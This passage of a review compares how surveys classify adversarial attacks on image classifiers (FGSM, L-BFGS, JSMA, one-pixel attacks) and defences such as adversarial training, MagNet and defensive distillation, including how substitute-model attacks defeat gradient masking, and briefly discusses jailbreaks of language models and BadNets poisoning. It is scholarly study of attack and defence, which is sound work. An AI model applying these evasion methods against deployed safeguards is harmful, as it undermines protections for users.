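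Biggio and Roli later adopted this view. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which they wrote with two colleagues, describes minimum-norm attacks as better suited to evaluating robustness, for the same reason. Although the attack they recommend for drawing the curve has changed, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still treats the curve as the main tool for evaluation. Maximum-confidence attacks remain the better test when the attacker works through a substitute model or the system reacts to low confidence.

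*Adversarial Frontiers* warns that, with either method, the attack is a search that may miss the smallest change and so make the classifier look more robust than it is. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli read the curve as an assurance that accuracy will not fall below a certain level if the change stays below a certain size. One can calculate that level exactly for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the curve shows only that accuracy falls at least this far.

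### Looking for an attacker who plays by these rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether anyone outside a laboratory would attack a system with small perturbations. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input, may add a change whose norm is at most $\epsilon$, and wins if the model misclassifies the changed input. Many of the papers presented this setup as a security problem.

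Gilmer and colleagues built on the taxonomies of Barreno, Papernot and their colleagues, but classified attackers more finely by what they can submit. They also distinguished attackers who choose their starting point from those who must work with one they are given.

| What the attacker may submit | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that people cannot detect | Given | None found |
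| Any change that preserves the content | Given | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Free | Banned visitors who disguise themselves from cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or payload | Free | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Free | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

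The attacker's motive determines who will look at the input and what changes they will tolerate. People watching a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side and don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a victim needs the victim to remain recognizable, but the people who see the pictures are neither his allies nor his opponents. Security guards are opponents of a disguised visitor, but they have never seen the visitor's undisguised face, so it doesn't matter how much the disguise changes it.

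Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that fits the first row and found no convincing case. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but if a subtle change fails, they can try a more obvious one. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted the usual examples. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of such cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who wants to get past a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses, since the mask might fool both.

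They also argue that a norm is a poor measure of whether people can detect a change. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but usually produces a large distance under any $\ell_p$ norm. Images at the same $\ell_2$ distance from an original can range from nearly identical to obviously damaged, so choosing a different $\epsilon$ would not solve the problem.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" gives the test set attack as its simplest objection. In this attack, the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the model gets wrong. Every defence the paper reviewed was open to this attack because none had a perfect score on ordinary test data. Several defences made the attack easier by lowering ordinary accuracy.

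Gilmer and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on handwritten digits. They tested the strongest known defence, by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They left each digit's strokes and the nearby pixels alone and changed the rest of the background without limit. People could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, caused an error after a median of only six attempts. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the defence was never meant to withstand either attack, but the results show that protection against small changes may help little once the attacker is free to make large ones.

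Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their critique, including one spam study that limited how many features the attacker could change but gave a realistic reason for the limit. They also accept that small perturbations may be worth studying for what they reveal about learning, as long as researchers do not present the work as security research.

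### Replies

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, used a separate subsection to disagree with its treatment of ordinary test errors. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The altered images that gradient attacks produce are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong. He proposed weighting a model's accuracy with and without an attacker by how often one is likely to be present. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure holds for one kind of attack, but designers who use the method must state how often they expect attackers, an assumption they would otherwise leave unspoken.

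In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow called small perturbations a "toy game" and did not defend them as a model of real threats. He compared them to the fruit fly in biology and considered them useful because the problem is both clear and hard. They also make testing easier because, if $\epsilon$ is small enough, the altered image certainly belongs to the same class as the original and researchers don't have to relabel it.

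Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, replied with a real application. Some ad-blockers recognize advertisements by how they look on the page. An advertising network can download the ad-blocker and study its classifier in full. The network has to get particular advertisements through and cannot substitute others, and it doesn't want users to notice anything odd. The researchers attacked seven visual classifiers and fooled them all. Against one type, which examines a screenshot of the whole page, they computed a universal perturbation that worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. In another attack, one Facebook user's altered picture made the ad-blocker hide a different user's post.

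This is probably the best answer to the challenge, because the starting point is fixed and the attacker has a commercial reason to be discreet. But the change may not have to be invisible. An advertisement with a faint but noticeable pattern over it would still reach viewers, which would put the attack in the second row of the table.

Experience with deployed systems has mostly supported the critics. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined machine-learning products with millions of users. It concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input, and that nothing confines them to tiny changes anyway. An attacker who can write pixels directly can replace the whole image, while any other attacker must put something in front of the camera. The paper also found that many weaknesses came from the way ordinary program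 code combined the outputs of several models, and no limit on perturbations would capture those weaknesses.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use norms. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, compares perturbations under norms with $p$ between 1 and 2. The common justification is now more modest than the claims Gilmer and colleagues criticized. In *Position*, a paper on the state of adversarial research, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and say the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

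The claim that this is "necessary" is convincing for image files, because an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, but it does not hold everywhere. The detector with weights 3 and 4 is at a distance of only 1 from an error, but an attacker who can only add instructions can never reach that error. An attacker who has to work through a camera may also be unable to make the tiny changes.

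Language models have made it harder to decide how much an attacker may change. A jailbreak is a text that gets such a model to produce content its developers have tried to prevent. Rando and colleagues explain that changes to images need a limit because the correct answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog also changes the label, but it isn't an attack. Instructions for building a bomb are unwanted whatever the user typed, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything. This is realistic, but it leaves them without a common measure of strength for comparing attacks and defences.

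Rando and colleagues also present the opposite view, that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones and had to give up a neat limit on what the attacker may change. They themselves recommend that papers state whether they are investigating a real vulnerability or trying to understand the phenomenon, and that papers with the second aim use narrow, well-defined problems like the old norm-bounded one. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to make much the same choice.

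## Sorting attacks by algorithm, task and dataset

A threat model does not specify how the attacker computes the attack. The deep-learning surveys devoted most of their space to that computation. By the end of 2017, the better-known algorithms had names, usually abbreviations, and researchers reported how well their defences worked against each one. Akhtar and Mian, and Yuan and colleagues, could therefore present the field as a catalogue, with an entry for each attack and a table comparing them.

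### Three algorithms

The L-BFGS attack takes its name from a standard optimization routine. To approximate the smallest change $r$ that gives an image $x$ the label $l$, Szegedy and colleagues used it to minimize

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l)$$

while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the network favours $l$, and the constant $c$ is the price of a large change. They tried a series of values of $c$, and for each one the routine had to recompute the gradient many times.

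Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on the image's true label $y$. The gradient shows whether brightening each pixel would raise the loss, and the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. For a linear model, this single step is the most damaging change possible when no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. A logistic regression that confused handwritten threes and sevens 1.6% of the time got 99% of them wrong under this attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

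A deep network is not linear, so the best direction can change along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\big)\big\}$$

They called this the basic iterative method. Clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. To target the least likely class instead, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts each step.

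Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limit they tried, 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Raising the limit to 32 made little difference, and at much higher limits even people could no longer recognize the images. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images at small limits.

### Akhtar and Mian's catalogue

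Akhtar and Mian depart from chronological order when it helps the discussion flow. For example, they discuss the one-pixel attack of 2017 before several older methods, directly after a 2015 attack that also changes only a few pixels.

Akhtar and Mian put attacks under real-world conditions in a separate chapter to help settle a debate in which some researchers had dismissed adversarial examples as a curiosity. They did not apply the division strictly. The chapter includes attacks on face recognition that researchers tested on a standard photo dataset. It also covers both printed images and attacks on commercial online services, which involve no physical object. In a sequel, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Akhtar, Mian and colleagues call an attack physical if the attacker has no access to the digital input, and real-world if the researchers tested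 it on a working system.

The 2018 table has twelve rows. For each attack, it gives the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack is targeted, whether the perturbation is universal, which norm measures it, and whether the computation takes one step or many. UPSET is both universal and targeted because it computes one perturbation per class that makes a model assign almost any image to that class.

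The last column rates each attack's strength in asterisks. Akhtar and Mian say they based the ratings on their impression of the literature, but they do not define strength. If it means success rate, L-BFGS should have more than three asterisks, since Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried. The one-pixel attack has the lowest rating, two asterisks, although it changes almost nothing and needs only the network's output probabilities. The ratings are more convincing where researchers had compared methods directly. For example, the basic iterative method has one more asterisk than FGSM, and the test on 50,000 photographs supports that ranking.

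### Seven disagreements

Eight entries appear in both surveys' tables. Besides L-BFGS, FGSM and the basic iterative method, they are:

- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes the few pixels that most help the attacker;
- the one-pixel attack;
- Carlini and Wagner's attacks, one for each of three norms;
- DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and pushes the image towards the nearest boundary;
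- universal perturbations.

The tables share five properties: knowledge, target, scope, norm and number of steps. The surveys disagree on seven of the resulting 40 comparisons.

| Attack | Property | Akhtar and Mian | Yuan and colleagues | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Norm | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Minimizes $\ell_2$ |
| L-BFGS | Steps | One shot | Iterative | Repeated optimization |
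| FGSM | Target | Targeted | Non-targeted | Raises the loss on the true label |
| FGSM | Norm | $\ell_\infty$ | "Element-wise" | Caps $\ell_\infty$ |
| Basic iterative | Norm | $\ell_\infty$ | "Element-wise" | Caps $\ell_\infty$ |
| JSMA | Norm | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_2$ | Counts changed pixels |
| One-pixel | Target | Non-targeted | Both | Counts success on at least one target class |

Four of the disagreements come from errors. Akhtar and Mian made three of them, all in the first two rows of their table, and their own text contradicts each one. The table lists L-BFGS under a norm other than $\ell_2$, but the text gives it an $\ell_2$ objective. The table also calls L-BFGS "one-shot", a term their glossary reserves for methods that do a single computation, which L-BFGS does not. It lists FGSM as targeted, but the text explains that FGSM uses the image's true label, so it cannot aim for a particular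 wrong one. They may have had in mind a later variant that they describe in the same passage, the one-step attack on a chosen class that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio derived from FGSM in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial images, had already labelled the original method "untargeted".

Yuan and colleagues made the fourth error by giving the wrong norm for JSMA. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports that this attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. In one version, the attack raised every selected pixel to full intensity, so the change was small only in the number of pixels affected.

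The other three disagreements come from unclear categories. "Element-wise" is not among the measures that Yuan and colleagues define, and for FGSM and the basic iterative method it amounts to a cap on $\ell_\infty$. The one-pixel attack can be classed as targeted or non-targeted, depending on what counts as the attack. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, counted an image as vulnerable if changing one pixel could push it into at least one target class. Each attempt to reach a given class is a targeted attack, but a success rate that accepts any class measures a non-targeted one. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) later ran the search with no target, by lowering the score of the correct class. Yuan and colleagues' decision to list the attack under both categories is therefore the better choice.

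The two tables can share an error. Both surveys give the basic iterative and least-likely-class methods a single entry and mark it non-targeted, which is wrong for the least-likely-class method. Yuan and colleagues were particularly likely to make this kind of error because their table sorts papers by reference number, so a paper that introduces two attacks gets one classification unless they list it twice.

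### One step or many

Yuan and colleagues call the number of steps "attack frequency" and make it part of the threat model because an attacker who must alter an input in real time may not have time for an iterative method. They give the example of reinforcement learning, where computation is already heavy and a one-time attack may be the only feasible one. They add that iterative attacks need more queries, though this matters only to an attacker who has no copy of the model.

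The category divides the literature unevenly, with two works under "one-time" and sixteen under "iterative". One of the two "one-time" classifications is questionable, because the paper, by Rozsa and colleagues, contains both a one-step method and another, called Hot/Cold, that Yuan and colleagues themselves describe as iterative.

The iterative group also includes attacks that require very different amounts of computation. With a perturbation limit of 16, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps per image. The one-pixel attack starts with 400 candidate pixels and, over repeated rounds, compares them with altered copies and keeps the better ones. Finding a universal perturbation takes repeated calculations on a whole set of images, but the attacker can then reuse it without recalculating. The number of gradient calculations or queries would be a better guide to which attacks an attacker has the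 resources to run.

The distinction between one-step and iterative attacks is still useful for predicting how an attack will behave. Yuan and colleagues report that images altered with FGSM, a one-step method, survived printing and photographing, whereas those altered with iterative methods did not survive well. They also report that one-step attacks transfer more easily to other models but are easier to defend against. Iterative methods make finer changes that depend on exact pixel values, which a camera disturbs. These attacks may transfer less well because they similarly depend on the details of one network.

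### Datasets and victim models

The benchmark dimension records which datasets and networks the original researchers used. Yuan and colleagues added it because inconsistent tests made attacks hard to compare. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs, is the most common dataset in their table, appearing in fourteen of the eighteen works. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, follows with ten, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with four. GoogLeNet is the most commonly attacked network, appearing in twelve works, but this entry covers several generations of Google's image networks. For example, Kurakin and colleagues attacked a later generation than Goodfellow and colleagues did.

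Sorting by dataset classifies experiments rather than attacks, because an attack's properties include its norm and number of steps but not the dataset it is tested on. L-BFGS is not limited to photographs, for example, nor JSMA to digits. Sorting by dataset is mainly useful for showing which published results a reader can compare.

The one-pixel attack shows why attacks need to be sorted by dataset. Both surveys report that it fooled networks on 70.97% of images with an average confidence of 97.47%. In a later version of their paper, Su and colleagues report success rates of 68.36% on CIFAR-10, with a confidence of 73.22%, and 16.04% on ImageNet, with a confidence of 22.91%. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so one pixel is a much larger share of it than of an ImageNet image. The result supports Yuan and colleagues' view that CIFAR-10 is too easy to attack and that ImageNet was the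 best test available.

They also observe that varied tests make it hard to tell whether adversarial examples come from the data or the model. This problem was already present in the first experiments, by Szegedy and colleagues. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the typical change per pixel was about 0.0065 for AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and between 0.058 and 0.14 for six models trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The MNIST models needed roughly ten times as much change or more, but both the images and the networks were different. Among these six models, the one that needed the largest change was also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of ordinary test digits.

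The entries are incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested FGSM on CIFAR-10, where a network misclassified 87.15% of the altered pictures, but Yuan and colleagues leave this test out. For L-BFGS, they list only one victim model, a large network trained on frames from YouTube, and omit AlexNet and all the MNIST models. Two of the eighteen works have no victim model.

Yuan and colleagues proposed a shared platform as a remedy, where attackers and defenders would work with the same data and paid online volunteers would check that people could still recognize the altered images. Google Brain had already organized something similar in 2017. It held contests for targeted attacks, non-targeted attacks and defences, and used 5,000 new images for the final test.

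### Beyond image classification

Both surveys also group attacks by task, which shows how quickly the methods spread. A second table in Yuan and colleagues' survey has sixteen rows for tasks other than ordinary image classification, and seven of them list a method first developed for image classifiers. Researchers could often reuse these methods by treating the new task as many classifications at once.

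In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. To hide the pedestrians, an attacker gives each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest background pixel as its target, and can then use the same kind of iterative method as Kurakin and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, researchers applied FGSM to the screen images that a game-playing agent sees, and found that altering only some of the frames was enough for the attack to work.

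Attacks on speech recognition required more adaptation. Researchers judge these systems by the share of words they get wrong, and this score has no gradient that an attacker can easily follow. Cisse and colleagues designed an attack called Houdini for such scores and used it to fool Google Voice. Attacks on text differed even more from those on images. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage and fooled all sixteen question-answering models they tested, though people had to correct the added sentences by hand.

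The categories applied less well to other tasks than the algorithms did. Yuan and colleagues enter "N/A" for the perturbation limit in eleven of the sixteen rows, and for the perturbation measure in nine. An $\ell_2$ distance would be a poor description of a distracting sentence, for example, because adding one is different from changing every word slightly.

### Finding and reproducing an attack

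Readers can look up "JSMA" or "DeepFool" in either survey and find the formula and the original source. Software libraries use the same names. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents FGSM as a function that takes $\epsilon$ as a setting and can clip the result to the permitted range. Akhtar and Mian credit public code with much of the field's growth, while Yuan and colleagues complain that most researchers had not released their code.

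The surveys' descriptions are a less reliable basis for reproducing an attack. Akhtar and Mian write that JSMA changes one pixel at a time, but Papernot and colleagues changed two at a time because very few single pixels met their conditions. Brightening a pixel had to raise the score of the target class and lower the total score of the other classes. In their example, one pixel raises the target score by 5 but also raises the others' total by 0.1. Another lowers the others' total by 6 but also lowers the target score by 0.5. Together they meet both conditions, raising the target score by 4.5 and lowering the others' total by 5.9.

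Akhtar and Mian's account of L-BFGS repeats a subtler mistake from Szegedy and colleagues. Both papers describe a search for the smallest $c$ that produces the chosen label. Since $c$ weights the penalty on the size of the change, a smaller $c$ allows a larger change, and the closest adversarial image normally comes from the largest $c$ that still produces that label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced Carlini and Wagner's attacks, correctly describes the search as one for the $c$ that gives the smallest distance. The CleverHans report also makes a mistake in its formula for FGSM, which leaves out the sign function. Without it, the formula gives the fast gradient value method, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists as a separate variant.

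### Attacks without an entry

A named algorithm is an odd unit for classifying attacks because it combines a problem with a way of solving it. In Biggio and Roli's framework, the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits define the problem, and the algorithm searches for a solution. FGSM and the basic iterative method would then be one attack, since both are ways to raise the loss as far as possible within the same limit. L-BFGS would be a different attack because it searches for the smallest change. The distinction matters to a defender because a network that withstands FGSM may have withstood only a crude search, just as the PDF detector of 2013 withstood an attack suited to linear classifiers.

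Some attacks need no algorithm and appear in neither table, such as covering a stop sign with a bag or waiting for the system to make an ordinary mistake. Anyone with a photo editor can make a photographic negative, which people can still recognize but networks often cannot. Akhtar and Mian mention negatives only in a list of miscellaneous attacks, not in the table. Sorting by task can also put an attack in an unexpected place. BadNets, which corrupts a network during training, appears among the attacks on road signs because its demonstration used a stop sign, although the survey otherwise leaves out poisoning.

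Neither table has a column for who would carry out an attack or what they would gain. The tables show that DeepFool is iterative and white-box, but not why anyone outside a laboratory would want the smallest possible change to a photograph. The grouping by task comes closer to showing a motive, most clearly for malware, whose writers want it to evade detectors. Yet Yuan and colleagues could fill in neither the limit on the change nor its measure in four of the five malware rows.

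## How the surveys classified defences

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley matched defences to their grid of attacks. They recommended regularization against attacks on training, secrecy against attacks on a trained model, and randomization mainly against targeted attacks.

Regularization adds a penalty for complex rules to the training objective, which leaves an attacker less complexity to exploit. Secrecy could mean withholding details of the model or deceiving the attacker. For example, a defender might let an intruder believe that the detector had never seen a certain attack, then watch for anyone who tried it. Randomization moves the decision boundary unpredictably, which most hinders an attacker who needs one specific input to fall on a particular side of it. In 2010 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues again used the taxonomy to suggest defences.

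The surveys of 2016–2018 kept all three ideas but mostly sorted defences by other criteria, such as when the defender acts, what he changes, or which property he wants the system to have.

### Regularization as preparation for the worst case

Biggio and Roli connect regularization to robust optimization, in which the learner trains against the most damaging changes an attacker could make:

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|r_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(y_i,\; w\cdot(x_i+r_i)+b\big)$$

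The attacker changes each training input $x_i$ by $r_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, to raise the loss $L$, and the learner picks the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that keep the resulting loss low. If the classifier is linear, the attacker can shift its score by at most $\epsilon$ times a measure of the weights' size. For the malware detector with weights 3 and 4, that measure is their sum, 7, if $\epsilon$ limits the change to each feature, and their Euclidean length, 5, if $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

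Penalizing one of these measures therefore prepares the classifier for the matching kind of attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved such an equivalence for linear support vector machines in 2009. Choosing a penalty therefore means making an assumption about the attacker. A spammer who drastically changes a few words gains most from words with very large weights, so the defender should penalize the largest weight, which spreads the weight over many words. Designers of spam filters had already tried this before 2010, guided by intuition.

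In the SoK, Papernot and colleagues also present regularization as a defence against poisoning. They describe an extra term in the training objective that makes a support vector machine less sensitive to labels an attacker has flipped.

### Past attacks and future attacks

Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* arranges defences in a tree. It first separates reactive defences, which respond to past attacks, from proactive defences, which try to prevent future ones.

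Their history of image spam is an example of reactive defence. In 2005 spammers began to put their messages in attached pictures, where text filters could not read them. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam pictures and with software that extracted the text. The spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much like the distorted text websites use to keep out bots, and defenders turned to classifiers that examined the pictures' visual features. To respond faster, Biggio and Roli recommend retraining the classifier often, having experts check its decisions, and collecting new attacks through honeypots, which are services left vulnerable on purpose. They think this can sometimes work better than trying to foresee every attack.

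The proactive branch divides again:

- Security by design assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the system and has no need to probe it. The defender trains a robust model or rejects inputs that lie far from the training data.
- Security by obscurity is for gray-box and black-box attackers, who send queries to learn what they do not know. The defender hides information, randomizes the system's answers or tries to detect the probing.

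This is the only scheme in the surveys that links its categories of defence to what the attacker knows. It also makes the drawbacks of a defence easier to see. For example, a classifier that rejects unfamiliar inputs draws a tighter boundary around each class, so it also rejects more legitimate inputs.

The design branch includes separate defences against poisoning. Biggio and Roli argue that malicious training examples must differ from the rest of the data, because otherwise they would have no effect, so the defender can treat them as outliers. The defender can remove them before training or use a learning method that outliers influence little. This argument overstates how easily a defender can find such examples. In the Berkeley group's test on SpamBayes, the filtering defence missed at least three quarters of the messages in the focused attack, even though that attack clearly worked.

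### Two meanings of "reactive"

Yuan and colleagues also divide defences into reactive and proactive, but they define the words differently. For them, a reactive defence detects adversarial examples after the network has been built, and a proactive one makes the network more robust before anyone generates adversarial examples. They knew the older usage, since they mention Biggio and his co-authors' review of proactive and reactive defences.

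MagNet, a defence published by Meng and Chen in 2017, falls on opposite sides of the two schemes. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce ordinary images, and works as follows:

1. An autoencoder reconstructs the incoming image.
2. A detector measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, and how much the classifier's output differs between the two. If either difference is too large, MagNet rejects the image.
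3. If the image passes, the classifier receives the reconstruction, which may have lost a small adversarial change.

Yuan and colleagues classify MagNet as reactive because it examines inputs to a finished network, while Biggio and Roli classify it as proactive because the designer can install it before the first attack. Biggio and Roli cite it under security by design because it rejects unfamiliar inputs. They also cite it under security by obscurity for its randomization, probably because it can choose among several autoencoders at random.

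The two surveys give retraining nearly opposite labels. Biggio and Roli call retraining on captured attacks reactive because it responds to attacks that someone has already carried out. Yuan and colleagues class adversarial retraining as proactive, although the researchers they discuss generate their own attacks. A company that asked for "reactive defences" could therefore get a detector from a reader of Yuan and colleagues, and a weekly retraining schedule from a reader of Biggio and Roli.

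Network verification fits the definition of "reactive" especially badly. Yuan and colleagues describe Reluplex, a method that can prove that no adversarial example exists within a small distance of an input. A designer could run it before releasing a network, when no attack had occurred. It was very slow and worked only for networks of a few hundred units.

### What the defender modifies

Akhtar and Mian sort defences by what they change rather than by time. The defender can modify the training or the input, modify the network, or add another network and leave the original intact. They also divide the last two groups into "complete" defences, which try to recover the right answer, and those that only detect an attack. This second distinction is probably more useful, because detection alone is not always enough. A login system can safely refuse a suspicious picture, but a car that rejects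 its picture of a stop sign still has to decide whether to brake.

| Defence | Yuan and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Akhtar and Mian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Reactive | Proactive, by design and by obscurity | Added network, detection only |
| SafetyNet | Reactive | Proactive, by obscurity | Modified network, detection only |
| Defensive distillation | Proactive | Proactive, by obscurity | Modified network, complete |
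| Adversarial training | Proactive | Proactive, by design | Modified training or modified network |

SafetyNet detects attacks from the pattern of active units in a network's later layers. Akhtar and Mian's "detection only" category fits SafetyNet but not MagNet, which, by their own description, also repairs images.

Their grouping describes the parts of a defence well, and an engineer who cannot retrain a purchased model would know to start with the added networks. But it separates defences that have the same effect. Adversarial training on simulated attacks counts as modified training, while the version by Madry and colleagues is listed under miscellaneous modifications of the network. Penalties on a network's gradients are also in the network group, although for a linear classifier a penalty on the weights can be equivalent to training on worst-case attacks. The first group also combines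 adversarial training with JPEG compression, which only discards some detail from an image before the network processes it.

### Attack and defence as a game

In game-theoretic models, the defender anticipates an attacker who adapts. Biggio and Roli discuss these models at much greater length than the other surveys do, and they criticize them.

This line of work began in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues proposed repeatedly simulating attacks and retraining the classifier, with no guarantee that the process would converge or produce a robust classifier. Later researchers looked for firmer results. Some used zero-sum games, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, to train classifiers that could cope with inserted, deleted or rescaled features. Others used Nash games, which are solved when neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and Stackelberg games, in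 which one side commits first and the other responds. They showed when such a game has exactly one solution, but assumed that each player knows everything about the opponent and the game. Some later models allowed for random strategies or uncertainty about the opponent.

Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers behave as these games assume. Adversarial learning has no fixed rules, and an attacker's aims may not match the function the researcher chose to represent them. To solve a game about spam, for instance, a defender might have to estimate how much the spammer minds misspelling "watch". If the estimate is wrong, the solution is a good defence against an attacker with different aims. The models also scale badly, because representing the possible attacks on data with many features takes a very large number of simulated examples. Biggio and Roli suggest comparing the assumed attacker with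 observed attacks, so that the reactive branch of their tree would help improve the proactive one.

In their account of older work, Yuan and colleagues mention only the game of Dalvi and colleagues. Akhtar and Mian have no category for games, and Papernot and colleagues cut their passage on the subject from the 2018 version of the SoK. Robust optimization keeps the idea in a simpler form, as a contest between an attacker who maximizes the loss and a learner who minimizes it. It assumes the worst case within a fixed limit, so the defender has to specify only how much the attacker may change the input, not the attacker's motives. Akhtar and Mian report that the defence of Madry and colleagues, which uses this approach, kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3. On small colour pictures, with a much smaller limit of 8/255, it kept 45%.

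### Secrecy returns as gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues object to the secrecy that Barreno and colleagues had recommended. They say it violates basic security principles like those of Kerckhoffs, whose rule Huang and colleagues had adopted in 2011. The objection is fair for a secret model but less so for some other secrets. Kerckhoffs allowed a secret key, which the defender can replace if it leaks, and a random choice the defender makes afresh each day might serve the same purpose. A model is a poor key because it is hard to replace and every output reveals something about it.

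Gradient masking hides something more specific, the slope that tells an attacker which way to change an input. Some defences did this without their inventors intending secrecy at all. In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's probabilities. Both use a temperature $T$ that softens the probabilities. With two classes, and a score $z$ that is positive when the network favours the first class, the probability of that class is

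$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Suppose $z = 40$ for some image. At a training temperature of 20, $p$ is about 0.88. After training, the defender sets $T$ back to 1, and $p$ differs from 1 by about $4\times10^{-18}$. A computer using ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1. A tiny change to any pixel leaves it at 1, so the attacker computes a gradient of zero, which doesn't indicate how to change the image.

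But the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and lowering $T$ does not affect that. An image that pushes $z$ below zero is still misclassified, although the attacker can't find it by following changes in the probabilities.

An attacker who can't get useful gradients from a defended network because its probabilities are flat can train a substitute model on its labels. The substitute has roughly the same decision boundary without the flat probabilities, so the attacker can use its gradients to find adversarial images, which often fool the defended network too. Papernot and colleagues conclude that this attack is likely to work against any defence that obstructs the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation with a modified version of an earlier attack.

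The surveys disagree about which defences count as gradient masking. Biggio and Roli put penalties on a network's input gradients under security by design, because these penalties make the classifier less sensitive to changes in its input. Papernot and colleagues discuss a similar penalty, used in "deep contractive networks", under gradient masking. Akhtar and Mian put such penalties under "gradient regularization/masking" and describe distillation separately because it was so popular.

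Either classification can be right, because a penalty may have either of two effects. It may move the boundary away from ordinary inputs, which is real protection, or it may flatten the output around them and leave the boundary where it was. In a deep network, the training formula alone does not show which has happened. A substitute attack is a better test, because if it succeeds, the wrong predictions are still there.

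### Defences sorted by the property they protect

Papernot and colleagues start from what the defender wants. Their groups are robustness to distribution drift, privacy, and fairness and accountability.

Distribution drift means training data and later data come from different distributions. The survey groups defences against both poisoning and evasion under this heading because it treats these attacks as forms of drift. Within this group, it separates gradient masking from defences against larger perturbations, chiefly adversarial training. In one experiment it reports, adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The survey also cites a test in which a network trained against one attack failed against another, so a low error rate against the attack used in training is weak evidence of robustness.

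In the privacy group, the central idea is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let $T$ and $T'$ now be two training sets that differ in at most one record, and let $A$ be a learning algorithm that makes some random choices. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(T)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(T')\in S] + \delta$$

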